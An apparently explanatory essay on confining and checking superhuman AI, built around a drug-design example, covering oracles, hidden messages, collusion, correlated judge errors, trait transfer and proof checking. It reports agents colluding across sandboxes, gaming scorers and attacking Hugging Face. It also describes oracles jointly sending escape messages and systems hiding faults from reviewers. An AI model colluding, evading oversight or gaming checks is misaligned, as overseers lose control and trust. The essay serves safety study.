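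Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this oracle is rewarded for answers that people have read, so it can earn reward by making self-fulfilling predictions. For example, naming a company might raise its share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. Chemistry questions meet this condition better than stock market questions, because a molecule binds to an enzyme equally well whether or not an oracle has recommended it.

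Suppose the drug company's chemists list ten molecules that they consider safe enough to make and ask the oracle to choose one. They could make that molecule and another picked at random from the list, test both, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose this kind of comparison for choosing research projects. The oracle only picks from the chemists' list and writes nothing itself, so the worst it can do is waste the company's time on a poor candidate.

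Suppose a company asks the system for a molecule that its chemists couldn't have thought of. In a standard one-line notation, a molecule the size of a typical drug takes perhaps fifty characters. A synthesis route with quantities, temperatures and solvents takes several thousand, which is enough to hold a persuasive letter or instructions that do something other than what they appear to do. Operators can reduce the risk by requiring a fixed format and having a simple program rewrite each answer in a standard form, which removes choices of wording or order that might carry a hidden message. Babcock and colleagues suggest adding noise for a similar reason. Neither measure affects the choice of molecule, which could itself be dangerous.

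A short answer may also be dangerous to follow, even if it is safe to read. If the toxicologists ask whether a compound is harmless and the oracle wrongly says yes, people could die because they relied on that answer. Limiting the length protects the reviewers from manipulation, but someone still has to check whether the answer is true.

The counterfactual oracle depends more on the system's motives than the yes-or-no design does. A single yes-or-no answer carries one bit regardless of the system's goals. The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but only because it is supposed to pursue nothing except its reward. A system that had picked up another aim during training could use every answer to pursue that aim and accept the lower score. A company that adopted confinement because it was unsure of its system's goals would therefore still need to be sure that the oracle's only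 goal was its reward.

### A scientist that writes in Sumerian

A channel can also limit the topics of answers. *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* (Variengien, 2024) proposes translating a large body of scientific text into Sumerian, a language of ancient Mesopotamia, and training a scientist system only on that text. A second, less capable system would translate the scientist system's answers into English only if they concerned medical research. The human operators would deal only with the translator.

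To manipulate the operators, the scientist would first have to trick the translator into passing its message on. If it escaped, it would have trouble persuading people online, because probably fewer than a thousand experts read Sumerian well. Any modern text in Sumerian would also be an obvious sign of where the scientist had been, and the language is easier to recognise because it has no known relatives.

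But Sumerian is poorly suited to chemistry. About five million words of it survive, according to the British magazine *Prospect*, while the datasets used to train language models often contain trillions of tokens (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026, *Common Corpus*). Almost everything the scientist read would have to be machine-translated, with many new words for things like enzymes. Variengien expects the result to be less than fluent and suggests Latin or an invented language instead. An invented language seems the more natural choice, since most of the technical vocabulary would have to be invented anyway.

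Another weakness is that the scheme depends on secrecy. If the scientist got hold of a dictionary or a copy of the translator, the language barrier would be gone. The scientist might also learn some English from fragments that the translation missed, as GPT-2 learned some French. Variengien presents the scheme as one possible layer of protection among several for systems at about the human level, and doesn't claim that it would contain a superintelligence.

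The drug-design system already has a simpler version of this safeguard. Its answers are structural formulas, and an ordinary program can reject anything else. The translator would be more useful for a system that has to explain its reasoning in sentences. Both filters check the subject of an answer but not its truth, so a recipe for a poison, described as a treatment for kidney disease, would still pass as medical research.

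### Can anyone prove that a system is contained?

Each of these measures might fail, so a company would like a proof that its system is safe before switching it on. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no general method can provide such a proof. Their argument is based on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

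Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker, a procedure called Harm(R, D) that always reports correctly whether running program R on input D will harm people. Take any program T with any input I, and build a new program, HaltHarm, that does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I, with no connection to the outside world.
2. If T stops, it carries out some harmful act.

HaltHarm runs the program T and then harms people, so it causes harm only if T stops. Running the perfect harm checker on HaltHarm would therefore show whether T stops. Since T can be any program, this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the perfect harm checker can't exist.

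Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a program if it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. A controller that did this would need the harm checker, so the controller can't exist either. They apply the result to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program and do at least one harmful thing.

The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the title suggests because it only concerns a checker that is right about every possible program. Another checker could approve only the programs it can prove harmless and reject the rest. It would fail the definition of containment because it would also reject many harmless programs, but a cautious company might still accept it.

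Particular cases can also have answers when the general problem has none. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the busy beaver problem, which is to find how much a very simple program of a given size can write before it stops. In 2016, about 40 programs of one size, called five-state, remained unsettled. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, although no method can work for all sizes. Settling it took decades of work on programs that fit on a single line, so the example is only mildly encouraging for analysing large language models.

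Engineers already use formal verification (proving mathematically that a program has some property) for restricted kinds of software such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues think this can't help with superintelligence, because such a system would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. A compartment is meant to remove those sensors and that input. Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that people safely use billions of programs without any proof, but they doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

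The drug company doesn't need to predict everything its system might do. It can run the system in isolation, stop it after a fixed time and read what it has written. The reviewers then have to judge one formula and one list of reactions, which may be very hard but requires them to analyse chemistry rather than all possible programs. The company could also formally verify the small program that controls the channel, to prove that it passes on nothing except a valid formula and a route below a certain length. The proof would hold however intelligent the system was, provided that the hardware worked as described and nothing bypassed the channel. It would cover only the form of the answer, so chemists and toxicologists would still have to find out what the molecule does.

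## Splitting work among systems that check one another

Besides a formula and a synthesis route, the drug company needs a dose, a pill that dissolves at the right speed, a plan for trials and a way to manufacture the drug in bulk. If each compartment covers one narrow subject, several must contribute, and someone has to combine their answers.

The answers also depend on one another. A coating that is safe with one molecule may react with another, so the system designing the coating needs to know something about the molecule. Every fact the operators pass along makes the two compartments a little less separate. In return, the company can use one system to check another. If its toxicologists can't tell whether a molecule will damage the liver, they can at least ask a different superhuman system to look for reasons it might.

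### Drexler's division of labour

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes how a large project could use many AI systems without putting any of them in charge. Drexler divides the work into four jobs:

- Proposing: generative models compete to produce plans and to criticise them.
- Choosing: people pick a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to point out problems.
- Executing: specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, competing to deliver reliable results on time and within budget.
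- Overseeing: other systems monitor spending, milestones and compliance with regulations, and report to people, who can change the plan.

For the kidney drug, several systems might each propose a molecule, while others search the proposals for signs of toxicity. The release board would then choose among the proposals. A strict compartment would not allow Drexler's executing agents, because an agent that orders chemicals is acting on the world. A more cautious company would have its staff carry out the steps instead.

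Drexler compares the arrangement to a human organisation, which can do far more than any one of its employees. In his view, neither the parts nor the whole would be "a superintelligent AI". But the whole could do much of what such an AI could do, so its safety depends on the parts not working together against the people they serve.

### When systems would collude

AI systems collude when they cooperate against their overseers' wishes instead of staying separate or checking one another. Many writers on AI risk expect superintelligent systems to collude unless people align them first. Drexler thinks this depends on conditions that designers can control. For each condition that helps collusion, he gives one that hinders it and a practical way to create that condition.

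| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Several systems compete to propose answers |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector can spoil it | Several critics examine each answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals | Critics and proposers have opposing objectives |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Each system connects only to those it needs |
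| Repeated dealings with visible actions | Single decisions with little visible | Fixed models treat each problem without memory of earlier ones |
| Shared knowledge of these circumstances | No such shared knowledge | Each system receives only what its task requires |

A proposer that wants the board to approve a poisonous molecule needs every critic to keep quiet, so a single critic that gains by exposing the fault can ruin the plan. In repeated dealings, a critic might keep quiet in exchange for a later favour. A critic that restarts from a saved copy after each answer can't remember or collect the favour.

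Having AI systems check one another works only if the human reviewers can recognise a good objection. A critic rewarded for finding faults also has an incentive to invent them. If one critic flags a proposed molecule as poisonous and three rate it safe, toxicologists who consulted the critics because they couldn't judge the molecule themselves must decide which to believe. The lone critic helps most when it can identify something the toxicologists can check, such as a laboratory test that would show the damage.

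Drexler also assumes that developers can control what information reaches each system during training and use. That would let them build systems with very different histories. But companies mostly train today's language models on much the same public text, and the cheapest way to get ten critics is to run ten copies of one model.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Critics can fail together without colluding. Suppose each of four critics misses one dangerous molecule in ten. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous molecule gets past all four one time in 10,000. If they all miss the same molecules, it gets past them one time in ten, as often as it would get past a single critic.

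In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. The average was about 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. For 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company matched more often. So did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

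The researchers then used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A toxicity critic that shares the proposer's mistakes would overrate the proposed molecules in the same way.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among AI judges, which are models that decide which of two responses is better. They turn the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

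n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their main group had ten judges, made from five fairly small models with two sets of instructions each. The average correlation was 0.206, so the ten were worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. The researchers also tested three much stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in about 5% of cases instead of 0.6%.

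Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, because where the key is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key hardly changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges. This result is less reassuring for the stronger judges, which make so few errors that a handful of bad labels could account for a good share of them.

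In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Spiro compares it with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, though that range comes from separate research. The 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, even those who worked independently.

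Using another type of AI judge, such as a decision model, may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models and decision models make correlated errors, although it covers only two decision models.

Mixing strong and weak judges was more successful. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, adding five small models to six of the strongest raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone on a general benchmark (91.5% against 93.3%), but more accurate on a set of safety comparisons (71.3% against 68%).

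The drug company can hold back a molecule whenever any critic objects, rather than taking a majority vote. A weaker critic with different blind spots may therefore be worth having even if it is often wrong. It still has to understand the molecule well enough to notice the problem, and this becomes less likely as the designs become more advanced.

### Traits that pass through training data

Systems can also come to share unwanted tendencies. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) started with a "teacher" model that had a particular trait, such as a fondness for owls or a broad tendency to misbehave, and used it to generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers picked up the trait, although the numbers seemed unrelated to it. According to a Nature Asia summary, traits such as a favourite animal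 are simple, and more complex ones need further research.

Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from one model to another. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points. The effect appeared even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so a person reading the training data could not have spotted it.

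Cloud and colleagues had found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same model, which suggested that using different starting models would be an easy remedy. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, again using number sequences and favourite animals. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of the students developed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and their preference typically rose by about 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and a different order of training text, only 19% of students exceeded the comparison group in this way, and the typical rise was 0.8 points, though one student's preference rose by 61 points.

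Transfer between two model families was also weak, at 2.5 points for the 14% of students that passed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found a weaker effect across different models. Starting from different models therefore looks like a good but incomplete precaution.

These results concern training, so a critic wouldn't pick up a proposer's traits just by reading its answers. The results matter when a company trains its critic on text that the proposer wrote, or trains both on text from a third model. Drexler's 2015 plan for making specialists also fits poorly with his later advice on diversity, because every specialist begins as a copy of the same nearly empty learner, and traits pass most easily between copies.

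### Two safe answers and one dangerous message

Splitting an answer between systems can create a danger that neither part has alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke show this with two of their low-bandwidth oracles. Suppose the operators are confident that no five-bit message can do harm. Five bits allow 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 messages, but the chemists want to choose among 1,024 compounds, which takes ten bits. They arrange the compounds in a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns, then ask Oracle A for a row and Oracle B for a column.

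The operators have considered 32 short messages for each oracle, but people will read the two oracles' messages together, and nobody has checked the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible combinations. If one combination would lead people to release both oracles, A can send one half and B the other without communicating. Each only has to work out which combination would succeed and send its own half. If several would succeed, the oracles have to settle on the same one, which is much easier for two copies of one model than for two very different systems.

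The operators can avoid this if they can check and reward A's answer before they ask B anything. Suppose all the compounds in a row share a central structure that chemists can test by itself. The operators ask A for a row, have the structure tested, reward A based on the result and shut it down. They then ask B for a column. A's reward doesn't depend on B's answer, so A gains nothing by sending half of an escape message. B could complete such a message only if A's honest answer happened to supply the right beginning.

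If the chemists can't judge the row until they have made the compound where the row and column meet, they can't reward either oracle until they have the combined answer. The oracles can then gain by colluding. Much of drug development is like this, because a coating that works well by itself may still be wrong for the molecule inside it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another began working together during tests in which each agent tried to break into a piece of software. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the incident.

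The first message on the main board appeared on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 agents had joined within a few hours. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, mainly as an attempt to find out how that program worked.

Having many agents made this collusion more productive, whereas Drexler expects large numbers to make collusion harder. Some agents handed out assignments and hundreds of others carried them out. METR thinks they reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. The rest didn't prevent it by staying out, because it could succeed without them.

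Self-interest didn't stop the agents from cooperating either. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". A design that relies on each system pursuing its own reward would have failed with these agents.

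Most of Drexler's other conditions did favour collusion. The agents could communicate freely, worked together for days, had similar objectives and were mostly copies of one unreleased model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes only about 5% of the activity to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident therefore shows the risk of counting many copies of one model as separate systems. It does not test Drexler's full arrangement, which includes varied critics and opposing goals.

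The investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. But METR cites OpenAI's own account that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, well before the attack.

OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, but they all used a service that nobody had designed to keep its users apart. Nothing at that point enforced the separation, which relied on an assumption about how the agents would behave. A company that wants separate compartments has to list everything that two of them can both reach, including software servers, storage, logs and scoring programs, and either remove each item or control what passes through it. The company could also leave a harmless marker in one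 compartment and check whether it appears in another.

### Systems that check one another without people

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes removing the human reviewers. It would isolate several very different superintelligences, each in its own box, where they can't talk to people or directly to one another. Each may submit a proof that it is aligned, ask for changes to its own software or hardware, and report hidden messages in the others' submissions. The rest vote on every submission without seeing one another's votes. Any system that the others catch hiding a message is shut down permanently.

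Negozio gives several reasons for leaving people out. People would be slow, they might not understand the proofs, and a clever system might persuade them to accept a false one. Contact with people would also give the systems a way to influence the outside world. Instead, the systems earn a reputation by voting correctly. A system leaves its box when it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have accepted its proof.

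No person decides which votes are correct, so the protocol looks for the largest group of systems that usually agree with one another and treats that group's majority view as the truth. Negozio compares this to a professor whose students blame a flat tyre for missing an exam. The professor asks each student separately which tyre it was. Students telling the truth will agree, while liars who haven't prepared for the question probably won't.

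The mathematics follows the same idea. If two honest systems make independent mistakes at rates ε₁ and ε₂, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which has the probability

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) + ε₁ε₂

If two honest systems are each wrong 10% of the time, they agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of votes. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time, as it would by chance. Under these assumptions, with ten systems and 200 votes, his formula gives about a 99% chance of identifying exactly the honest ones.

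The coin-toss assumption is hard to defend. Liars can name different tyres because a car has four, but votes in this protocol are yes or no, which leaves only one false answer. Two systems that always lie will therefore always agree, even without communicating. If such systems outnumber the honest ones, they form the largest group and the protocol accepts their false answers as true. A subtler system could vote honestly for years and lie only about the proof that mattered. The formula also requires honest systems to make mistakes independently, and today's models do not.

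Negozio acknowledges that the protocol doesn't explain how to build sufficiently different superintelligences or how to box them, and that adding boxes raises the chance that at least one system escapes. If each of ten boxes had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%. Unlike confinement under human review, the protocol also aims to let a superintelligence out. A drug company could still borrow its rule that critics can't see one another's verdicts, which prevents them from copying each other.

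### How much each reviewer should see

A company that keeps people in charge has to decide how much of the project each person sees. A toxicologist who reviews only a pill's coating can't notice that it reacts with the drug molecule. If the company divides the review the same way as the work, the compartments stay separate, but nobody can judge the finished pill.

A reviewer who sees everything could notice the reaction. But all the compartments would then share that reviewer, much as OpenAI's agents shared a service. If the molecule system's answer mentions a problem, the reviewer may describe it in the next request to the coating system, and so carry information between two otherwise unconnected systems. The reviewer will also read any message the compartments have divided among them, as the chemists did with the row and the column.

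The company can limit the first of these problems by having different people review the design and write the requests. The release board could see the complete design but only approve or refuse it, while other staff write requests on fixed forms without seeing the other compartments' answers. Little would then pass from one system to another through the board. But the board would still have to read the whole design, including any message that no single compartment could have sent.

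## Which answers a person can check

The drug company's release board has to judge molecules that its own chemists could not have found. Whether it can do so depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one, which varies widely from question to question.

Factoring, which means finding the smaller numbers that multiply to make a given number, has one of the largest gaps between the work of finding an answer and the work of checking it. Anyone can confirm with a pencil that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but someone who has only the 8,051 must try one possible divisor after another. The gap widens as the numbers grow. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core. A laptop can multiply the two factors in well under a second. That multiplication shows whether the factors are right, no matter who supplied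 them or why.

The factors of a number are a checkable output, meaning that people can test whether they are correct with much less work than it takes to find them, and without trusting their source. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on mathematics teaching, calls this a bounded check. A student can substitute a proposed solution back into an equation without knowing how to solve it. Deciding whether an equation correctly describes a growing population is an unbounded check. It takes about as much skill as doing the work, and often more, because in Osano's view a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

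Whether a person can check an answer also depends on how broad the claim is. A laboratory can test whether a molecule blocks a particular enzyme. No single test can show that the molecule harms nobody, because that claim covers every patient, every dose and every other drug a patient might be taking. Much of what a release board wants to know is similarly broad.

### Four kinds of output

A computer program can check some outputs, such as formal proofs, and an experiment can test others. For some outputs, the best available check is expert judgement, and some have effects that appear only after people use them. One answer from the drug-design system contains all four kinds of output.

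| Best available check | Parts of the drug-design answer |
|---|---|
| A program | Whether the formula describes a possible molecule; whether the atoms balance in each reaction |
| An experiment | Whether each reaction works; whether the compound blocks the enzyme |
| Expert judgement | Whether the plan for trials is sensible; whether a compound nobody has made looks likely to damage the liver |
| Use over time | Rare side effects; cancer after ten years of daily pills |

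Because the company's rules require approval before synthesis, the board at first has to rely on expert judgement for questions that an experiment could answer later.

Experimental results also need interpreting. A compound can seem to block an enzyme when it has really interfered with the dye used in the test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes a similar problem at A-Lab, an automated laboratory that reported making dozens of new inorganic materials. Other researchers later questioned whether it had identified its products correctly.

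Ding and colleagues also examined 24 working systems that automate parts of research, mostly in computing, where checking ought to be easy. The developers of 83% of them had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A company can at least require such records before its reviewers look at a result.

### What a proof checker certifies

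Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A person or an AI system writes a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails, even if the argument sounds persuasive.

This makes formal proof a very effective filter. People can write the statement in advance, accept only answers with a proof that Lean verifies, and discard everything else unread. A million-line proof then takes no more of their attention than a ten-line one.

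Five physicists used Lean in much this way in 2026. On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, meaning that the mathematics physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces rests on a consistent foundation. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean version, which runs to about a million lines, corresponded to the problem. They "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. Although OpenAI had chosen them, the physicists did what a release board would have to do, and approved a proof they could not have produced.

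They had to compare the Lean version with the problem because Lean certifies only the statement it receives. When OpenAI made its announcement, the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* complained that nobody outside the company could tell whether "existence" meant existence in a limited volume or throughout infinite space, as the official prize problem requires. Lean could accept a correct proof of either. The post later concluded that OpenAI was apparently claiming the stronger result.

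Nobody has a formal definition of "safe for people with kidney disease", whereas mathematicians can at least write down what they mean by existence. The drug company could write a mathematical model of the body and ask for a proof that the molecule does no harm in the model, but pharmacologists would still have to judge how closely the model resembles a patient.

A certificate also doesn't verify the text that comes with it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If the proofs differ, anyone who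 studies the paper is studying an argument that Lean never checked.

The checker may also have faults. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, treat mathematical software as a simple oracle for one subject and warn that a more capable system might exploit its defects to manipulate the user. They focus mainly on computer algebra programs, which calculate answers without deriving each one from axioms, and recommend connecting them to proof checkers. Lean's kernel is small enough for experts to inspect, and programmers have written separate checkers that can test the same proofs. To get a false theorem past all of these checkers, a system would have to find a flaw they share.

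### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, claiming results on 372 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. Many of the proofs had Lean versions. OpenAI warned that the many without them might contain errors, and a representative said that about half the results had been published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

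The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also corrected 14 more, and says its own audit found the problems. Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this includes only the fatal errors that OpenAI found in its own work within a day, so the true rate could be much higher.

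Outside mathematicians struggled even to read the papers. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly better approximate answers to many optimisation problems are out of practical reach. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Aaronson was still fairly sure the conjecture had been proved, because the proof had a Lean certificate.

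Someone has to read the results that have no certificate, and confirmation has been slow. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the findings. In November the Hindustan Times article still described the laboratories' papers as almost impenetrable. The clearest outside confirmation of an OpenAI result that autumn was the physicists' verdict on its work on Yang–Mills theory, which was not among the 722.

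UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the same panel has asked AI companies to publish Lean proofs and explain how they selected their problems. Selection matters because a flawed proof of a famous conjecture looks more impressive than a correct proof of a minor one. A company that publishes the most impressive results from 4,000 attempts may be picking out errors, unless it checks the proofs first.

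OpenAI had been more careful in August, when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with a Lean certificate for every result. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Lean doesn't check whether an idea is new. Novelty would matter to a drug company applying for a patent, but it wouldn't matter to the company's patients.

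### Asking for a program instead of a decision

Some tasks become easier to check when people ask for a different kind of answer. In *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, Rivelli (2025) proposes that very capable AI systems should write ordinary computer programs to run power plants, economies and other critical processes, and should never run these processes themselves. People would inspect each program and decide whether to use it. Approved programs would run on conventional computers without the AI system.

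Suppose the drug company wants to adjust each patient's dose. If an AI system chose every dose, someone would have to review every choice. Under Rivelli's proposal, the company would instead ask the system for a dosing rule based on weight and kidney function. Pharmacists could calculate the dose for every combination of the two before any patient took a pill, and engineers could prove that the rule never gives a dose above a set maximum. Doctors would still have to decide what the maximum should be.

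Rivelli would require the system to write its programs in separate modules that engineers can test one at a time, with comments that explain what each module does and how it serves the whole. Rivelli also says engineers should formally verify the most critical parts and keep monitoring the program once it is running.

He relies heavily on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. But operators can make a language model nearly deterministic by turning off the random choice of words, and nobody would understand it any better. The dosing rule is safer because pharmacists can read it. A superintelligence might write a deterministic program of ten million lines that no person could follow.

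Rivelli recognises part of this problem. Some simple programs behave in ways that nobody can predict without running them, so he recommends avoiding such programs where possible and monitoring those that can't be avoided. He also accepts that no arrangement can guarantee safety against a sufficiently advanced system that is trying to deceive people. When a program is too complex for its reviewers, he suggests they ask the AI system to explain it in conversation. This seems a mistake, at least for a confined system, because it would bring back the persuasive covering letter that the drug company kept out of the channel.

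### Could the reviewer have done the work?

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that human review of general-purpose AI is incoherent for many of the tasks people want to give it. Their subject is policing. Suppose an AI system reads a thousand pages of case files and summarises them for a detective. The detective won't notice that the summary omits a crucial witness unless they already know about the witness. A detective who approves the summary without reading the files hasn't checked it for such omissions, and reading them takes the work the system was supposed to save.

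They have no such objection to narrow AI. A face-matching program gives a score, and researchers have measured how often such scores are wrong. The officer adds other information, such as that the suspect was abroad at the time, and doesn't need to check how the program reached its score.

The argument depends on the assumption that people can't recognise an error without working out the right answer themselves. This is false for factoring, and the physicists who accepted the Yang–Mills proof did not have to rediscover it. These cases don't refute Relins and Birks, who limit their claim to certain tasks, but they do show that the argument fails wherever an easy check exists. Easy checks can also miss problems. Relins and Birks cite a study in which computer code that passed its automatic tests was often still unfit for use.

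Experts can check some answers only in part. A chemist may notice that step four of a synthesis route needs a temperature at which the product breaks down. That is a good reason to reject the route, even if the chemist couldn't have designed a better one. Finding no fault is a much weaker reason to approve it, because the fault may lie in chemistry that nobody at the company understands. A system can still be useful when its reviewers could have done the work themselves. If a chemist can check in two days a route that would have taken two years to find, the company gains a great deal, as long as its chemists stay in practice.

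The argument is strongest against long written analyses, where the worst mistake may be something left out. For the drug company, these would include a summary of the toxicology literature or a case for skipping an animal test. Limiting the output to a formula and a route avoids some of this trouble, but it doesn't make the system narrow in Relins and Birks's sense, because they count anything built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, however narrow the product looks. The face-matching program's error rate was also measured on the same task it will perform in use. Past tests are a weaker guide to a superhuman drug designer, which is valuable because it proposes molecules unlike those anyone has tested.

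### What review is worth in numbers

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 10 of them are harmful. If people used every output, 1% of what they used would be harmful.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 10 of them harmful. A reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest approves 2 harmful outputs and about 940 harmless ones, which lowers the harmful share from 1% to about 0.2%. If the reviewer can't tell harmful outputs from harmless ones and rejects 5% of both, an average of 9.5 harmful and 940.5 harmless outputs are approved, and the harmful share is still 1%.

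The two reviewers look much alike from outside. The careful one rejects about 58 outputs and the other rejects 50, so a manager who counted rejections would think both were doing the job. What matters is how differently a reviewer treats the two kinds. If *c* is the share of harmful outputs the reviewer catches and *f* is the share of harmless ones wrongly rejected, then

odds of harm after review = odds of harm before review × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *f*)

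For the careful reviewer, the last term is 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21. For the other reviewer, such as a detective who approves summaries without reading the files, it is 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, so review changes nothing.

A strict filter can be worth using even if it rejects many harmless outputs. If it catches 99% of harmful outputs but also rejects half of the harmless ones, the harmful share of what passes drops to about 0.02%. Formal proof is a strict filter of this kind. A rule that allowed the release of only fully verified results would have held back about half of OpenAI's October release, including many results that are probably true.

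Percentages can also mislead when a single failure would be a disaster. The careful reviewer still approves two harmful outputs in every thousand. That may be tolerable if each is a drug that causes a rash, but not if either could start an epidemic.

The 80% catch rate also depends on the kind of fault. A company can estimate it by planting faulty molecules among the real ones, but only with faults that its own chemists know how to plant. A system that deliberately puts its faults where reviewers don't look could lower the rate towards 5%, the level at which review is worthless.

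### When AI systems do the safety research

Training can lower the catch rate even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose developers train a system on the careful reviewer's verdicts, so that it stops producing the 8 harmful outputs the reviewer would have caught. When the same reviewer checks the outputs before release, they miss the 2 harmful ones that remain. Using the reviewer's judgement for both training and checking leaves the harmful share at 0.2%, the same as using it for only one of them.

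This is a particular worry for plans to have AI systems research AI safety. In one version, AI agents study the next, more capable system and estimate how likely it is to be scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Human researchers review the work and decide whether to release the new system. Each new system then helps assess its successor.

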